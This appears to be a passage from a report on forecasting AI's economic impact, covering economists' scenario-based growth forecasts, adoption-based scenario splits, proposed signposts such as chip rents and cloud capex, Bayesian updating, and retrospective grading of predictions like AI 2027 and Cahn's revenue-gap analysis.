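Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about growth within a scenario. Economists also differ on how likely rapid progress in AI capability is, with a quarter of them giving it a chance of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress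 meant 15% growth, the same difference in probability would raise it by 1.7 points.

Disagreement about capability should count for more when the scenarios lead to very different outcomes. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

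### Cunningham's opposite view

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 published forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Several of the lowest use Acemoglu's method or his assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks will be profitable to automate. The highest, from Epoch AI and from Korinek and a co-author, assume that AI will eventually automate nearly everything.

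Published models, however, are an imperfect guide to what people believe. Ege Erdil, the Epoch AI model's lead author, says he does not expect 30% growth over the next decade. In that model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, while the surveyed economists expected 3.3% growth in a world where AI *could* do most of them. Different beliefs about adoption and economics must explain some of that gap.

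The survey may understate disagreement about capability. It probably missed people with the most extreme expectations, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled results so that a few answers would not dominate. Two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may also have had different AI in mind. Because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, it counts disagreement over which of those two is more likely as disagreement about growth.

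The category of disagreement within a scenario also covers more than AI's effects. About two thirds of that disagreement arises in the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may differ about trade or the ageing population. Even so, the part from the rapid scenario alone is 5.6% of the total variance, far more than the 0.3% from disagreement about capability. Cunningham is probably right about the extremes of the public debate, and Karger and colleagues are probably right about mainstream economists. A planner who consults mainstream economists will therefore learn more by asking how they think firms will use AI than by asking how good it will get.

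### How far to trust the answers

The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, or 2.5%. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had chosen for its prominence. Participants were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. Correcting for experience and region lowered a headline result, the median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

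Economists may struggle to forecast growth in a scenario they don't expect. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance, and no past economy had AI like that described in the scenario. Some may have relied on the historical growth chart shown beside the question. If disbelief lowered the forecasts, economists who thought rapid progress less likely should have expected less growth from it. The evidence for this is inconclusive, since they expected slightly more growth than the others for 2030 (3.5% compared with 3.3%) but less for 2050 (3.3% compared with 4.0%).

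Only some of the forecasts can be checked against events. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute looks forward to learning whose predictions were most accurate. But at most one of the three scenarios will be the best match for what happens, so nobody will be able to score the growth forecasts for the other two.

Professional forecasters have also missed a productivity boom. According to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, the information technology boom was well under way by 1995, but the consensus in a leading American survey did not move until 2000. The article also warns that "new economy" enthusiasts were years ahead of the data, and that some of their projections failed.

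Broad agreement can also be misleading because experts disagree more on some questions than on others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation across all its questions about AI, compared with about a sixth of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts.

Probabilities about AI also need a date, because they become outdated within months. The slow scenario has AI completing half of one-day software jobs by the end of 2030. In METR's tests, models were completing half of 12-hour tasks in February 2026, the month the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.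 METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before that survey closed. A planner working in late 2026 should probably lower the 38.6% chance of slow progress.

### Splitting a scenario by adoption

A single growth figure for each level of capability hides the outcomes that matter most to a lender. The economists' rapid scenario for 2030, for example, has a 14% chance and growth of 3.3%. In an invented split of that scenario, growth is 6.0% if firms adopt the technology quickly and 2.4% if they do not, and quick adoption has a one in four chance. The average is then 0.25 × 6.0 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.3%. A split like this is plausible, since 23% of the economists expected growth of at least 5% in this scenario.

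| Future | Chance | Growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress, slow adoption | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Rapid progress, fast adoption | 3.5% | 6.0% |

The weighted average is still 2.47%, but the spread has widened. Before the split, no scenario had growth above 3.3%, and the chance of growth below 2.5% was 38.6%. Now there is a 3.5% chance of a boom, and the chance of growth below 2.5% has risen to 49.1%.

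The probability assigned to fast adoption has little effect on the average growth forecast but a large effect on the chance of 6% growth. If fast adoption had a 10% chance within the rapid scenario, the overall average would be 2.39% and the chance of 6% growth would be 1.4%. If it had a 50% chance, those figures would be 2.59% and 7%. Two planners could therefore publish almost the same growth forecast even if one thought 6% growth was five times as likely as the other did.

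The difference might not matter much to a government estimating average tax revenue, but it matters a great deal to the owner of a data centre that can repay its loans only if customers arrive quickly. In three quarters of the 14%, the models are very capable but the data centre is short of customers. An owner who counted the whole 14% as good news would therefore overstate the chance of rapid progress with fast adoption by a factor of four.

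The slow and moderate scenarios need the same split, but with different odds, because better models should attract more users. A planner therefore has to estimate the odds of fast adoption separately for each level of capability. The survey gives the median share of work hours that economists expect to involve AI in each scenario, but not the odds that use will be much higher or lower.

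## Choosing early signs and checking scenarios against events

A signpost is an observable measure that planners choose in advance because its value would differ between scenarios. If they choose it afterwards, they can fit almost any news to the scenario they already believe. For example, an owner who gives fast adoption a one in four chance needs to know, before signing the next contract, what would justify changing that estimate.

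A useful signpost has to give different readings under different scenarios early enough to inform a decision. Someone ordering computing capacity needs to see the difference before placing the order, one to two years ahead of delivery. The measure also has to be published often enough to show a trend, and the people it describes should have little chance to inflate it.

Start-ups' "annual recurring revenue" often fails that last test. 董's *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”* reports on a September podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which the investor Aram Verdiyan described a start-up that claimed to have gone from nothing to $5 million in a month. The start-up had multiplied one month's sales by 12, none of its customers had reached a renewal date, and start-ups of this kind were selling to each other. Verdiyan guessed that perhaps one in nine of them had real recurring revenue of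 a few million dollars.

### Why GDP is a poor early sign

Korinek and colleagues report that almost all of the divergence between their three scenarios comes after 2027. We calculated the values for the start of 2028 in the table below from their curves, ignoring unemployment. The 2030 figures come from the paper.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
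| Work done with AI, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| GDP above the no-AI path, start of 2028 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 8% |
| GDP above the no-AI path, start of 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The extreme scenario would already be hard to miss by 2028, so "almost all" is a little strong. But GDP would be a poor guide to whether the economy was on the modest or the substantial path, because growth in the two differs by about one percentage point a year until then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised a single quarter's productivity growth by more than that, and a burst of data-centre construction could raise GDP growth by as much before the buildings were in use.

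The share of work done with AI is a better sign, because by 2028 it is nearly twice as high in the substantial scenario as in the modest one. Nobody measures it directly, so a planner has to rely on several partial measures.

### Seven signposts

The thresholds below are this report's own untested proposals for the end of 2027. Planners facing a different decision should choose others.

| Signpost | Source | Latest value | Favours fast adoption (own threshold) | Favours slow adoption (own threshold) |
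|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-using firms that use it in three or fewer business functions | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 57% | Below 40% | Above 50% |
| Finished software compared with coding activity | Demirer and colleagues | Releases up 30%, commits up 180% | Releases up at least half as much as commits | Releases up less than a quarter as much |
| Average spending on AI per employee at US firms | 董 | $12 a month | Above $40 | Below $20 |
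| Future purchases that Anthropic's customers have committed to | Anthropic's share-sale filing | $10.8 billion, under a quarter of a year's revenue | More than a year's revenue | Still under a quarter |
| Rents for older AI chips | EconoTimes | Rising in late November 2026 | Steady or rising for two quarters | Down more than 30% in a year |
| Spending plans of the four largest cloud companies | Fitzgerald | One cut of $5 billion, because of late deliveries | No cuts blamed on weak demand | Two companies cut by 10% or more and blame demand |
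| Work that no person has to check | He and colleagues | 32% of code changes at one company had no human review | A court system, medical regulator or large insurer accepts unchecked AI work in routine cases | None does |

The first two rows measure depth of use and finished output. They are hard to manipulate, but nobody publishes them regularly. The question about business functions came from a special supplement that the Census Bureau would have to repeat. Releases on GitHub are easier to track because other researchers can recount them.

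Spending is very uneven across firms. In the same podcast, the investors put spending at the top 1% of firms at $7,000 per employee a month, almost 600 times the average. A few heavy users could therefore raise the average while most firms changed nothing, so the median would be a better measure if it were available. Because prices are falling, low spending is weak evidence of low use, though it is still bad for lenders that financed data centres.

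Long contracts are an ambiguous sign of adoption. 董, in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*, reports claims by Andreessen Horowitz's partners that suppliers had sold key components as far ahead as 2028, that chip prices had fallen and then recovered, and that resellers were charging four times the original price. The partners were launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure, so they had a reason to stress scarcity. Buyers also place long orders with suppliers just before a glut, when they are all afraid of missing out. A law firm's three-year contract for an AI tool is better evidence of adoption, so the table uses customers' commitments.

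The reason for a cancelled or delayed order matters as much as its size. Microsoft's cut, for example, is weak evidence about demand. Cahn (2025), in *AI in 2026*, suggested watching for cloud companies that store new AI chips instead of installing them, which would show that buildings were late. New servers that no customer wants would point to slow adoption.

### How far one reading should change the odds

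Suppose the owner starts with a 25% chance of fast adoption, or odds of 1 to 3, and thinks steady rents for old chips are three times as likely if adoption is fast as if it is slow. If rents hold steady, the odds triple to 1 to 1, which makes the chance of fast adoption 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Even that may not be enough to change a decision. Suppose the earlier lender, who should make a loan only if the chance of default is below one in six, has a borrower who will default if adoption is slow. After two favourable readings, the chance of slow adoption is still one in four, which is too high to justify the loan. A third favourable reading would lower it to one in ten.

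The readings also have to be independent. Chip rents and cloud companies' spending plans can both rise because AI developers want more computing for research, and then the second reading adds almost no information. A new rule from a medical regulator has different causes, so it adds more. A planner should therefore prefer a mixed set of signposts to several that track the same demand for computing.

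### What happened to earlier predictions

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the remark, which he has since withdrawn. Slow adoption therefore does not explain why his prediction failed there. Hinton misjudged the effect of adoption, because a tool that helps radiologists read scans need not replace them. One hospital may have grown for other reasons, but its experience shows that heavy use of AI and more hiring can go together.

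In June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in *AI's $600B Question* whether AI was earning enough to pay for its chips. He started with Nvidia's expected annual revenue, which must have been about $150 billion. He doubled it to include the rest of the data centre, then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips to serve customers a 50% margin, which brought the revenue needed to $600 billion. OpenAI's revenue was then $3.4 billion, and even after generous guesses for what the large technology companies would earn from AI, the shortfall was $500 billion.

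Revenue has since grown sharply, but so has the revenue needed to justify AI spending. 中财网's *AI需赚3万亿美元回本 科技巨头现金流压力大* (2026) reports Cahn's July update, in which $1.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 requires about $3 trillion of revenue. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was 0.6% of the amount required then, while OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $118 billion a year, or 4% of the new amount. The gap in dollars is still about five times as large as before.

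Cahn's comparison sets a harsher standard than it appears to, because chips bought in one year earn money for several. Spread over five years, the original $600 billion is $120 billion a year. Most of the revenue was missing, as Cahn said, but Cahn was wrong, on the finance, to expect one "final surge" in demand for Nvidia's chips. Whether investors will get their money back is still an open question, partly because Cahn gave no date by which they should. A better test is whether the large cloud companies' free cash flow rises sharply in 2028, as the economist Torsten Slok, cited in the same report, says they expect.

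The research firm Futuriom made a purely financial mistake when it forecast a drop in capital spending (capex) by large cloud companies. In *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, Jander (2025) told investors in April 2025 to expect a fall of 20% to 30%. Five of these companies were about to spend more than 22% of their revenue on capex, compared with between 11% and 16% in the previous four years. If revenue stayed the same, going back from 22% to 16% would cut capex by 27%, near the top of Jander's range.

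Spending rose instead. A 27% cut from a year earlier would have brought the four American companies' third-quarter capex to about $83 billion, but it was over $210 billion. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent more than $515 billion, about twice as much as in all of 2024, according to Fitzgerald. Jander had correctly said that AI adoption was still growing, but did not ask whether that growth gave the companies a reason to spend outside the old range.

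### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They included many near-term predictions that others could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, marked their own work the following February:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
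|---|---|
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The best score on a standard programming test rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| "Personal assistant" agents struggle to win wide use | Correct |
| Coding agents begin to change programming | Broadly correct |

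Overall, they judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. People who grade themselves may be lenient, but an independent tracker with 66 testable claims gave a similar figure, about 70%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. The 65% average is based on equal weights for each category. If every prediction counts equally, the February average rises to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing capacity, which was mostly on schedule. A planner should choose the weights before seeing the results.

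The capability forecast had been too fast, but it then proved too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue is also ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company at $55 billion a year in 2026.

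Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review found *AI 2027* largely right about revenue, power use, data-centre spending and coding, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. The scenario therefore did better on capability and finance than on the effects of adoption.

### Mistakes that recur

The most common mistake is to use one date, or one speed, for both capability and adoption. Slowing everything in *AI 2027* to 65% of its original pace moves the events of 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. But revenue was ahead of the scenario's schedule and test scores were behind it, so no single speed fitted both. Forecasters in a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite made the same two errors. They expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor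 of two. A warning sign of this mistake is a forecast that gives a year for AI's "arrival" without saying what people will be using it for by then.

Cahn avoided this in December 2025 by making three predictions for 2026 that could be checked separately: data centres would fall behind schedule, artificial general intelligence would come to seem further away, and adoption would keep rising. Data centres were delayed, at least at some of Microsoft's suppliers. The prediction about general intelligence looks wrong, since some prominent forecasters now expect it sooner. The evidence on adoption is mixed, because revenue soared while the share of American firms using AI barely moved between December and May.

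People also mistake early pilots for diffusion. The start-up that multiplied one month's sales by 12 is an extreme case, but a large company that announces a trial of AI agents can create the same impression. A sign of this mistake is a count of customers, users or projects with no figure for renewals or for how much of the work has changed. Jander at Futuriom made the distinction, noting that many business projects were still proofs of concept.

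Expecting a return to an old average is reasonable only if something will cause the return. Historical lags are a good starting point for estimating adoption because approvals and reorganisation still take time. A ratio of capex to revenue has no comparable reason to return to its average, except that companies eventually run out of money or willing lenders. A forecaster who relies on that average should be able to say which of these will happen, and roughly when.

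The last mistake is to move a date without changing the reasoning. A forecaster who says in 2024 that a crash is two years away, and repeats it in 2026 with the same argument, has learned nothing from the delay. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they did change their method. They had relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, although nobody knows what length would let a company do without programmers. They added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Their dates had moved later during 2025, so the revisions don't simply reflect growing excitement.

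### When to revise a set and when to discard it

A planner can agree on a rule before the readings arrive:

- If at least one scenario predicted the reading, keep the set and change the odds.
- If events follow a scenario's causes but at a different speed, revise the set. Name the input that was wrong, correct it and let the dates follow.
- If two successive readings of the same signpost fall outside every scenario, and the measurement is sound, discard the set.
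- If the main cause in the scenarios turns out to be wrong, discard the set even if its numbers still fit.

The rule requires two readings outside the set because a single one is common. If each of seven independent signposts has a 4% chance of such a reading even when the scenarios are sound, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25%. Discarding the set after a single such reading would therefore waste a lot of good work.

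Lifland and colleagues faced a surprise of this size in November. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. They forecast from only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, but a forecast based on so small a part of a model relies on its least plausible settings. They also made simpler projections without the full model and looked for the reason it had failed, but reached no firm conclusion. This was a sensible response to a single estimate, especially as METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the next estimate is as high and they still cannot explain it, they should replace the model.

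Sometimes events rule out one scenario but leave the rest usable. For example, a planner can drop or update the outdated OECD scenario in which AI stalls at four-hour software tasks, and keep the other three. The UK government's set has a more serious gap, because none of its five scenarios describes highly capable AI that few people use. If that happens, changing the scenarios' odds won't help.

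A public record of predictions makes the failures harder to forget. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely each event seemed at the time, so a planner should record a probability with each prediction.

The record should also include the reason behind each prediction, because a scenario can be right by accident. Suppose a planner expects law firms to use little AI in 2028 because courts insist on human checking. Use is low that year, but the courts relaxed their rules in 2027 and the obstacle is now a shortage of computing capacity. The adoption figure matches the scenario, but a planner who kept relying on it would watch for a court decision and could miss the new data centre that will bring the next change.
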